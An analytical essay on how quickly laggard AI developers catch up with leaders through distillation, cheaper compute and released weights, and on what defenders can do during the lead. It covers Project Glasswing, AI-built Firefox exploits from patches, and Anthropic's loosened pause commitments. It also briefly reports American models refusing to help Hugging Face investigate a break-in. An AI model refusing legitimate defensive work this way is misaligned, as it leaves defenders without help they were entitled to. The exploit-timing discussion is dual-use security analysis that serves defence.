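A laggard that only copies a leader's model cannot start until that model is available. If the leader keeps the finished model private for r months, and the laggard then needs d months to collect answers from it and train on them, the laggard reaches that model's level at least r + d months after the leader did, even if the copy is perfect. With two months of private use and three months of collecting and training, the lag is at least five months, and the leader spends that time building a better model.

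More computing power or better technique can reduce d, but never to zero, and the leader controls r. Distillation therefore ties the laggard's pace to the leader's. A faster leader supplies better teacher models, which helps the laggard keep up, but a leader that keeps its best models private sets the laggard back. Distilled models are also imperfect copies, as the R1 students were, so the real lag would be longer than r + d.

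Developers who distil other companies' models can still overtake them, because no developer only copies. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, therefore went too far when he concluded that Chinese developers who distil American models "can never get ahead". Lambert recalls that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which had learned from the larger Claude Opus, was for a time the company's best model. A student model can also combine the strengths of several teachers. Moonshot allegedly drew on 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, and a student that took the best from each could be better overall than any one of them.

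Reinforcement learning can take the student further. GLM-5.3 scored 13 points higher on ExploitBench than GPT-5.5, one of its alleged teachers. Z.ai ran the test itself, but that alone can't explain such a large difference. Any ability a laggard has beyond its teachers' must come from its own training, as would any lead.

Cutting off distillation would lower risk mainly in the near term. In the earlier worked example, suppose it lengthened a careless laggard's lag from six months to nine. Total risk in the first year would fall from 7.0% to 4.1%, but the laggard's contribution over five years would fall only from about 42% to 40%. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that the setback would be temporary and would hurt independent developers most, since large technology companies have plenty of data of their own.

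Kevin Xu, who writes Interconnected, argues that leaders may gain from letting some distillation continue, because developers that rely on it never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead, and losing it would force them to. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who had trained a Qwen model on answers from OpenAI's o1 similarly warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. If they are right, blocking distillation could lengthen the lag now but make competitors more independent later, when leaders could no longer slow them by withholding a model.

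## Cheaper training, shared methods and limits on computing power

A laggard can also catch up without copying a leader's answers, because training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. Pilz and colleagues attribute this to better chips and better algorithms. The number of calculations chips can do per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms need fewer calculations for the same result. In image recognition, the number needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. As a result, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

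Cheaper training lets more developers afford any given capability (the access effect) and lets each developer build a more capable model with its existing budget (the performance effect). Laggards therefore reach the leaders' earlier capabilities while the leaders advance too, so cheaper training alone does not close the gap.

### Why leaders arrive first

Pilz and colleagues follow three developers: a large company that pushes the frontier, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. Suppose their budgets for computing power stay fixed at 729, 81 and 1 units, while the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. These numbers are invented, but the rate is realistic. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could train one for a tenth of the price.

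| Year | Units needed for the capability | Who can now train it | Large company's budget compared with what is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,187 | Nobody | A third |
| 1 | 729 | The large company | Equal |
| 3 | 81 | The moderate company as well | 9 times |
| 7 | 1 | The individual as well | 729 times |

The moderate company has a ninth of the large company's budget and arrives two years later. In general, if the leader has B times the laggard's computing power and the computing power required falls by a factor of k each year, the laggard arrives log B / log k years after the leader.

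Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to spread in this order too, because most will probably appear first in general-purpose models that need a lot of computing power to train. They conclude that overseeing the biggest spenders can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Their conclusion supports the frontier-only rule with an expiry date, which is year 3 in the example.

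A leader's restraint likewise gives only temporary protection. If the large company finds in year 1 that a model with this capability is uncontrollable and refuses to deploy it, the moderate company can still build one in year 3. The leader may also miss the danger. Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, people may discover some dangerous capabilities only after a model is widely available.

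The leaders' advantage shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model gains almost nothing and other developers catch up. Some attacks may also have ceilings, such as break-ins at small, badly protected companies. For any that do, laggards will eventually be as dangerous as leaders.

### Why laggards arrive sooner than their budgets suggest

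Real lags are much shorter than two years. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models trailed by four months on average in early 2026, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with lags ranging from 4 to 14 months.

One reason is that the computing power needed for a given capability falls faster than threefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that better software alone cuts it about sixfold a year. But that doesn't fully explain the short lags, because even at that rate, a laggard with a tenth of the leader's computing power would be about 15 months late. Anthropic's spending lead over MiniMax and Z.ai is more than tenfold.

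Laggards also add computing power. If a laggard triples its supply each year while the amount required falls sixfold, its position improves 18-fold a year, enough to close a tenfold gap in just under 10 months. Comparing total spending also exaggerates the gap, because leaders use many of their chips to serve customers.

The rest probably comes from other developers' work, through distillation, published methods and released weights. A laggard also knows which goals are reachable and can skip some experiments that failed for the leaders. But the leaders have become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. Some laggards are more open. For example, *GLM-5* (2026) describes the stages of Z.ai's training process, which any rival, including the leaders, can read.

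The cost of matching a capability that another developer has already reached may fall much faster than Epoch AI's figure of sixfold a year. The forum post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a sixtyfold annual fall. A tenfold cost gap would then close in about seven months, which is similar to the observed lags. That rate may already include the benefits of distillation and shared methods, so those should not be counted again. Modern reasoning models also do much of their computation while answering, so training cost no longer captures the full cost of a capability, as a discussion under the post points out.

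### Frontier performance on a home computer

The access effect eventually reaches individuals, who can download a model someone else trained. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on the GPQA Diamond science test in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small open models to specific benchmarks, so the practical lag may be somewhat longer.

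A firm that rents out chips can limit misuse by checking its customers' identities, watching for suspicious activity and cutting people off. When someone runs a downloaded model on a home computer, no company is left to intervene.

More recent figures track test scores rather than the lag itself. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) looks at the best open-weight model that could run on Apple's most expensive laptop at a given time. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index among such models rose from 10 to 47, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB. Developers achieved much of this with models that use only a small part of their network for each token, and users compressed the models by storing each parameter less precisely. The scores come from uncompressed versions, so a laptop user would get slightly worse results. A score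 4.7 times as high also doesn't mean a model is 4.7 times as capable.

The largest open-weight models are too big for home computers. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and would need about 190 GB of memory even if compressed to two bits per parameter. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman forecast that a gaming card with 32 GB of memory will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. GLM-5.2 was about as capable as a leader's model from December 2025, so the forecast implies a lag of nearly two years, twice the upper end of Epoch AI's range. Osman calls the forecast conservative. If it is right, anyone who wants to misuse the best open-weight models will need servers for some time, and companies that rent out servers will still have a chance to notice the misuse.

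Running a model also gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell five- to tenfold a year. If the price of hacking falls as fast, the Firefox attacks that cost about $1,000 each with GLM-5.3 would cost $100 to $200 a year later.

### Building on released weights

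Pretraining, which produces a base model, is usually the most expensive step in making a large model. Z.ai pretrained the base for GLM-5 on 27 trillion tokens. Post-training then turns the base model into a useful assistant or agent, and a developer can improve a model by repeating this stage without pretraining again. Z.ai, for example, attributed GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training on the same base model, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026).

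The model's score on ExploitBench more than doubled in two months, and its score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose from 46% to 67%. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had added training tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws.

Other people could have started from the same weights. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* notes that Z.ai had released GLM-5.2's weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. If pretraining takes nine tenths of the computing power needed to build a model, someone who starts from released weights needs only the remaining tenth. If requirements fall threefold a year, a developer starting from scratch would have to wait about two years for the same reduction. Because others can keep training an open-weight model, tests on its release day measure the least it will be able to do.

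Few people seem to have taken this route in public. On Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3* had about 410,000 downloads in a month, but its page listed only 3 versions that others had trained further, compared with 37 compressed ones. Private versions would not appear there. Post-training a model this large still takes many chips, suitable tasks and skilled staff, so other AI companies and governments are the most likely to do it well.

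Post-training may also improve some skills more than others. GLM-5.3 gained 21 percentage points on DeepSWE but only 8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, when using tools. If this pattern is general, modifying released weights would increase the danger faster in hacking, where a program can check each attempt automatically, than in biology. But one pair of models is weak evidence for a general pattern.

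Z.ai reused its old base model again in November. Faisal (2026) explains in *Zhipu Ships GLM-5.4, a Loop Transformer Coding Model With Vision* that GLM-5.4 continues training from the GLM-5 base and runs 28 of its layers twice, which makes the network deeper without adding parameters. Z.ai says this lets a model with 750 billion parameters match ones with 2 to 3 trillion, but Faisal notes that the company launched it without benchmark results, so the claim still needs testing. Z.ai also held back the weights. In *GLM-5.4*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's plan to release them after "necessary safety hardening".

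### Spending and chip controls

Leaders can offset the access effect by spending more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

The lag widens slowly if the leader's computing power grows only somewhat faster than the laggard's. If the leader's grows fourfold a year and the laggard's threefold, a tenfold gap becomes about 13-fold after a year, and the laggard's delay in the earlier example would grow from just under 10 months to just under 11. A laggard whose computing power stopped growing would fare much worse. It would need 15 months to reach the leader's current level, and the leader's growing budget would lengthen each later delay.

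The US has both loosened and tightened the export controls meant to restrict that supply. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the review of some chip exports to China. In May, the bureau confirmed that the licence requirement for advanced chips also covers the foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).

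A rule that took effect on November 19 also limits Chinese developers' ability to rent American chips in other countries. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* that anyone supplying US chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if the centre gives companies from embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, 750 of them would take about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4, in 2023, was the first model trained with more operations than that. The amount allowed without a licence is therefore far too small to pretrain a frontier-sized model, though it could be enough for a good deal of research and some post-training.

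Chip controls have several weaknesses as a way to keep laggards behind. Distillation could undercut them, as Reuters reports, because it lets a developer benefit from computing that its rivals have already paid for. Scarcity also encourages efficiency, and an analyst told Osmonbekov that this had happened in China. If Chinese developers publish their cheaper methods, the controls will have strengthened the access effect for everyone. The controls also don't affect weights that are already public.

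Companies that support the controls may gain from them. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic called in July for tighter controls to extend the American lead.

### Research that leaders keep to themselves

The access effect is weaker if the leaders keep their new methods private. Pilz and colleagues raise the possibility that AI models will become good enough to improve chips and algorithms. A leader could then run many of them as researchers and keep the efficiency gains for itself. METR's evidence that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress suggests that this has begun.

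If public methods improve sixfold a year and a leader's private methods improve twelvefold, the leader gains an extra twofold advantage each year. A laggard using public methods would need 4.6 months to make up that difference, so its lag would grow by that much every year this continued. The lag would grow faster if the leader also kept its best models internal, because laggards could not distil or study them.

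A laggard with a good enough model could automate its own research, but it would have fewer chips to run the automated researchers, so a shortage of computing power would hold it back in research as well as in training. If the gap between it and the leaders widened as a result, the change should be visible in test scores, at least for released models. In simulations with artificial data, Epoch AI could reliably detect a twofold acceleration within two to three months.

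### Late 2026 forecasts

Most forecasts from November 2026 are that Chinese developers will fall further behind. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on anonymous sources, says that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source attributed part of the delay to better safeguards against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the launch into early 2027 or later.

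Moonshot is more exposed because it rents computing power abroad to train its models. If it lost that access entirely, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, which would delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). If each major model is two months behind the leaders at release, Moonshot's average lag is five months with six months between releases and eight months with twelve. Another laggard could release a better model in the meantime, in which case the best laggard's lag would grow less.

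Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could lag the frontier by up to nine months. That would be about twice the recent average for open-weight models but well within the range of 4 to 14 months that Epoch AI has recorded for Chinese models since 2023. Even under this pessimistic forecast, Chinese developers would be no further behind than they have been at times since 2023.

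Other developments suggest the gap may stay short. Moonshot is looking for more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, and Z.ai has switched on part of a data centre that runs on Chinese chips. If GLM-5.4 performs as well as Z.ai says, the company has found a partial substitute for a larger base model. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* extrapolates its trend to a score of about 75 by May 2027 with the same amount of laptop memory, though it does not guarantee that the necessary innovations will continue.

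The delays concern new base models, which matter most for dangers that laggards' models cannot yet pose, such as attacks on well-protected networks. The delays do not prevent attacks that GLM-5.3 can already carry out, because Z.ai released the model's weights on August 28, 2026.

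## What defenders do with the months of lead

Nobody can undo the release of GLM-5.3's weights, so defenders can reduce the harm only by making the model's targets harder to attack. The lag lets defenders with access to the best closed models start this work before the same abilities might become available without the same safeguards. AISI calls this period preparation time and estimates that laggards trail by four to seven months in hacking, which would give defenders about that long.

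In 2025, Toner described a similar period and called it an adaptation buffer. It begins when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and ends when attackers can do it. AISI's version starts when defenders have a frontier model to work with, but Toner's can start earlier, with a reliable forecast. Toner's also includes measures that need no AI, such as teaching critical infrastructure operators about the attacks they are likely to face. Suppose a leader's model gains an ability in June and an open-weight model matches it in November. Defenders who learn of the ability in June have five months. If they had known in March, from tests of earlier models, that it was coming, they would have eight months, even though no developer had slowed down.

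*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. Repairing a software flaw counts as adaptation because the flaw stays repaired after the laggard catches up, whereas delaying the laggard changes only how far the capability has spread. In the earlier worked example, defences that removed 80% of every hazard just as the laggard crossed the danger threshold cut the first year's risk from 7.0% to 1.9%. The best evidence on how much real defenders can do in a few months comes from Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview.

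### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on April 7, it said Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company kept the model from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could search important software for flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more on June 2. Fasano and colleagues describe the project as a head start for defenders and treat GLM-5.3 as the arrival of the models that defenders were meant to get ahead of. By that reckoning, the first partners had just under five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out on August 28, and the later ones had just under three.

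Organisations that searched their own code made fast progress. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months.

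Outsiders cannot check how much most partners have fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own products without those repairs appearing in Anthropic's public figures. The exception is open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and which often depends on volunteer maintainers. Anthropic scans this software itself and publishes the totals. Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for November 2:

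| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Reports to maintainers, some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Flaws for which maintainers have released a fix | 629 |

The security company VulnCheck interprets the same data much more harshly. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's count of 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), 202 flaws were marked fixed as of September 8, eleven days after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. Over the next eight weeks, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes.

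KIberblick explains most of the difference between the two counts of fixes. VulnCheck counts the 217 entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw that maintainers have repaired, whether or not they replied to the report. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its sharp tone. But even Anthropic's figure is only 12% of the flaws it has reported. In May, maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, or 14%, and Anthropic expected many more patches soon because the usual 90-day repair period had only just begun. The two percentages cover different mixes of flaws, but they don't suggest that maintainers are catching up.

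The low share partly reflects how new many of the reports are. Anthropic's ledger grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 between September 8 and November 2, so maintainers may have had only weeks to deal with most of them. By November, it also included 1,654 duplicates. A duplicate can be good news for users if someone else's report has already led to a fix, but it also suggests that other people, possibly including attackers, can find the same flaws.

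### Why fixes take longer than finding flaws

Defenders are mainly short of people. In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down its reports. By October, Anthropic was short of reviewers too, so it had begun letting projects request a scan and check the results themselves, Poireault reports. It sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. Maintainers get warnings sooner this way, but they have to check them as well as write the fixes.

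Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could count, the curl project rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. Outside firms confirmed a much higher share, 94.2%, of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only 17% of all candidates and count a flaw as valid even if the maintainer sees no need to fix it. Curl is also a poor sample of the 680 projects because it is a single, well-tested program.

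Other results suggest that fixing can go much faster when someone has the staff and authority to do it. Anthropic says business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a Claude security tool with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. It attributes the speed mostly to customers repairing their own code. KIberblick, which runs a small scanning project and checks each finding before reporting it, says maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. Neither comparison involves the same software as Glasswing, but both suggest that having more people to check and repair what existing models find would help more than a stronger model.

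SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic has offered $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers. The credits pay for AI work, so they will ease the shortage only if the AI checks and fixes flaws as well as finding them. If it mostly finds more flaws, the backlog will grow.

Users then have to install the fixes. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that companies often test an update first to avoid crashes, and that many updates require shutting systems down. Exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to the credit-rating company Moody's, cited in a news report that Poireault links to. If checking a flaw takes three weeks, writing a fix two, and installing it three months, the total is about 18 weeks, slightly longer than a four-month lag but well within a seven-month one. If automatic updates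 reached everybody within a week, the total would be six weeks, far less than even the shorter lag.

Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login and detailed activity logs, because none of these depends on a particular patch arriving in time. These measures can also protect an organisation against flaws nobody has found yet.

### When a published fix helps the attacker

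A repair can reveal the flaw it fixes. In October 2026, Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to turn unshipped Firefox fixes into working attacks. Each attempt was limited to 48 hours, and the fastest took 12. An attack cost about $1,000, but the whole project cost over $100,000, including building a realistic test environment, so a newcomer would have needed more than $1,000 to start. An attacker who had already done that work could repeat the attack cheaply.

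The leaders had this ability earlier. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches and another eight from 21 Windows patches for which it had no source code. Keeping a program's code secret therefore does not prevent this kind of attack, though Ament and colleagues have not tested whether open-weight models can build exploits without the source. Defenders had nearly five months between the June report and the October result, and less than three between the report and GLM-5.3's release.

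A few months of repairs may not be enough, even for Mozilla, which used its early access as well as any known partner. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", which is reasonable for old flaws, since a program contains only so many and a capable model can help find them. But developers keep changing their software and publishing fixes, and each fix gives attackers a clue before every user has installed it. Months of preparation don't help with fixes published after the laggard's model is public.

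The time that matters for these attacks is therefore measured in days. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Suppose a fix becomes public at a random moment in the week, all users update at the end of the week, and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit. Users would then be open to attack for an average of 1.8 days per fix. If the attacker needed only 12 hours, the average would be 3.0 days. Daily updates would remove the exposure in the first case and reduce it to about three hours in the second. Real users are exposed for longer because some fixes spend time in a test version first and many people update late.

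Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them from test versions to users faster. A software maker could make both changes during the months of lead, and they would protect against every later model too. The researchers found that the attacks on the most recent versions relied on a second, unpublished flaw. They reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27, so similar attacks should now be harder.

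Similar attempts on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about as much on them. This is some evidence that strong defences still work against a laggard's model. That may soon change, since better instructions or the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro might succeed. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

### Harm and defence with open-weight models so far

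There is still little public evidence of serious harm from open-weight models. In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. An agent is software that lets a model take actions, and an open-source agent can run a closed model as well as an open-weight one. The case shows that attackers use freely available AI tools against governments, but not that the attack depended on a laggard's model or did much damage.

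Harm could grow even if the average flaw is no more likely to be exploited. Suppose attackers exploit 1% of known flaws. If AI doubles the number of flaws discovered each year from 50,000 to 100,000, attackers will exploit 1,000 instead of 500. These totals are invented but realistic, since VulnCheck counted 93,450 publicly catalogued flaws for 2026 by November 9.

VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, or 0.45%, and takes this as a reason to doubt the warnings about Mythos. The low number could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers noticed them, which was the purpose of the project. Many of the flaws are also recent, so attackers have had little time to use them.

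Open-weight models also help defenders, especially those outside Glasswing. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models refused to help. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, in the Linux kernel and other widely used software. The company also offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. The resulting bug reports could help a good deal, but many would go to the same volunteers who already have too many.

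Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated. In an example reported by The Next Web, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Both may be right about different targets. A browser maker can fix a newly discovered flaw for 200 million users with a single update, while a hospital may have to test the same fix against old equipment it cannot easily switch off.

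### Biology and the harms a few months can reduce

Software defenders can examine code for the same flaws an attacker would use and send out an update to fix them. Biological attacks are harder to defend against because the attacker chooses the disease, and countermeasures take time to make and distribute. Pilz and colleagues doubted that a better biological model would make it easy to counter what a weaker one had helped to create.

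Britain authorised the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was a record for a new disease, but it relied on years of earlier research, and most people waited months longer for a dose. Most estimates put laggards only three to eight months behind the leaders. A developer that discovered a dangerous biological ability in its newest model therefore could not count on a vaccine arriving before laggards' models had the same ability, even if everyone knew which disease to prepare for.

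Most of Toner's examples of biological defences would help against many diseases. They include a universal flu vaccine, drugs that work on a wide range of viruses, better disease monitoring and stockpiles of protective equipment. The vaccine and drug research could take years, but buying masks and expanding existing monitoring is quicker, so a lead of months would help there. Toner also suggests screening orders for custom-made DNA, which a company could do fairly soon with existing tools. But an attacker will go to a seller that does not screen, so the protection depends on the least strict seller.

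Defenders' lead may already be over for one biological danger, AI that could help novices create known pathogens. Toner judged in 2025 that this lead had begun, because OpenAI had said its models were close to that ability. If biological skill spreads as quickly as general capability, models without strong safeguards may have reached the same level around the end of 2025. Stockpiles and screening would still reduce the danger now, but defenders would have missed the chance to have them ready before those models arrived.

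| Harm | What defenders need to do | Value of a few months' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on old flaws in software that updates automatically | Find the flaws and ship fixes | High, because this can take weeks |
| Attacks on old flaws in volunteer-run software | Check and repair thousands of reports | Moderate, unless more people help |
| Attacks on organisations that update slowly | Install fixes and strengthen networks | Low to moderate, depending on how early they start |
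| Attacks that use newly published fixes | Shorten the wait for every update | Low for any one flaw, but enough to change how updates work |
| Engineered diseases | Screen DNA orders, stockpile equipment, develop medicines | Some for screening and equipment, little for new medicines |

The ratings are based on defenders facing one new danger at a time. Toner warns that adaptation may fail if AI advances so quickly that several dangers arrive at once, and this has started to happen in hacking. By December, GPT-6 Astra could break into a hardened network that earlier models could not. Defenders now have to prepare for laggards to match that ability while most of the open-source flaws Anthropic has reported since the spring still have no fix.

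## When a leader cites a less careful rival as a reason to relax its own safeguards

Leaders could give defenders more time by slowing down. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in which it promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026, mainly because of what less careful rivals might do during a pause.

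Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to add safeguards while others kept deploying models without them. It says the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic repeats the argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. It acknowledges there that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

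The change affected future safeguards more than present ones. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic kept its existing protections, including the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, but gave up its commitment to add stronger ones later. For example, it now recommends that the whole industry secure its models against state-backed theft, but no longer promises to do so alone. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which is much weaker than a promise to pause.

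### Karnofsky's defence and GovAI's assessment

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal capacity on the day it came out. He thought the old policy's next levels would have required protection against state-backed attackers, and that Anthropic could not have achieved this in time without pausing, potentially for years. Anthropic (2026) made a similar point when it announced the change, citing the research organisation RAND's judgment that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

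Karnofsky also expected some companies not far behind the frontier to treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He thought the old commitment was distorting Anthropic's risk assessments. Staff felt pressure to conclude that a model was still under the threshold because they knew that declaring it over could greatly damage the company. He did not rule out a future pause to raise the alarm, but he opposed promising one in advance.

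Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) but give their own views, were rather negative about Anthropic's change at first and became more positive. They agree that Anthropic faces a collective action problem, and they would rather it be honest about its limits than make a promise it would not keep. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also think a pause would have been a credible warning, and that a report admitting high risk while justifying deployment will attract less attention.

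They also worry that some of the eleven other companies that had adopted similar frameworks might use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own. Axios has reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, though this does not establish that Anthropic's decision was the cause.

If Anthropic believes that AI developers are together creating a high risk, it can still go ahead if it argues that its own models add little to the danger from other developers' models. It must then publish a report that compares it with its competitors and explains how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role in that decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These rules make the argument easier to check, but Anthropic still assesses its rivals itself, and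 it has a commercial reason to overestimate how capable they are and underestimate how careful they are.

### Which rivals count

Anthropic's early policies let it loosen its restrictions in response to a rival in narrow cases. The 2023 policy allowed this only if a rival was so reckless that a global catastrophe was imminent. In 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to any developer that had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

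OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar exception, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is vaguer. The company's decision to adopt its own measures may depend on whether "relevant organizations" adopt similar ones.

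| Policy | What the rival must have done | Whether a laggard counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Come close to causing a global catastrophe | Only in that extreme case |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Passed a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Yes, once it is near the threshold |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Developed a "highly capable" model, or be about to | Only if it will soon have one |
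| OpenAI, April 2025 | Released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Yes, if OpenAI considers it a frontier developer |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Failed to adopt similar measures | Unclear |

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's older policies started from strong safeguards, which the company could lower if rivals did not match them. Version 3.4 instead starts from weaker commitments, which the company strengthens if its rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

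These stronger commitments apply to "highly capable" models. Anthropic considers this threshold met if models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from AI doing the research. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expects from future models.

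Anthropic promises to delay such models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If competitors have one or soon will, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

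Neither promise in Anthropic's policy applies if even one competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, is careless or too secretive for Anthropic to judge. This is the weakest-link rule, restricted to developers near a fixed threshold. The policy does not define "soon", but a laggard four months behind might affect Anthropic's obligations, while one years behind would not.

OpenAI's exception is easier to justify for safeguards against misuse. Once a laggard releases a dangerous model without safeguards, a leader protects people less by refusing the same help, and its refusals can hinder defenders such as Hugging Face. But this justifies relaxing safeguards only for capabilities the laggard's model already has. The release of GLM-5.3 might justify letting more people use a leader's model for exploits that GLM-5.3 can already build, but not offering everyone GPT-6 Astra's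 ability to break into hardened networks, which no laggard has matched.

### Who would overtake a leader that paused alone

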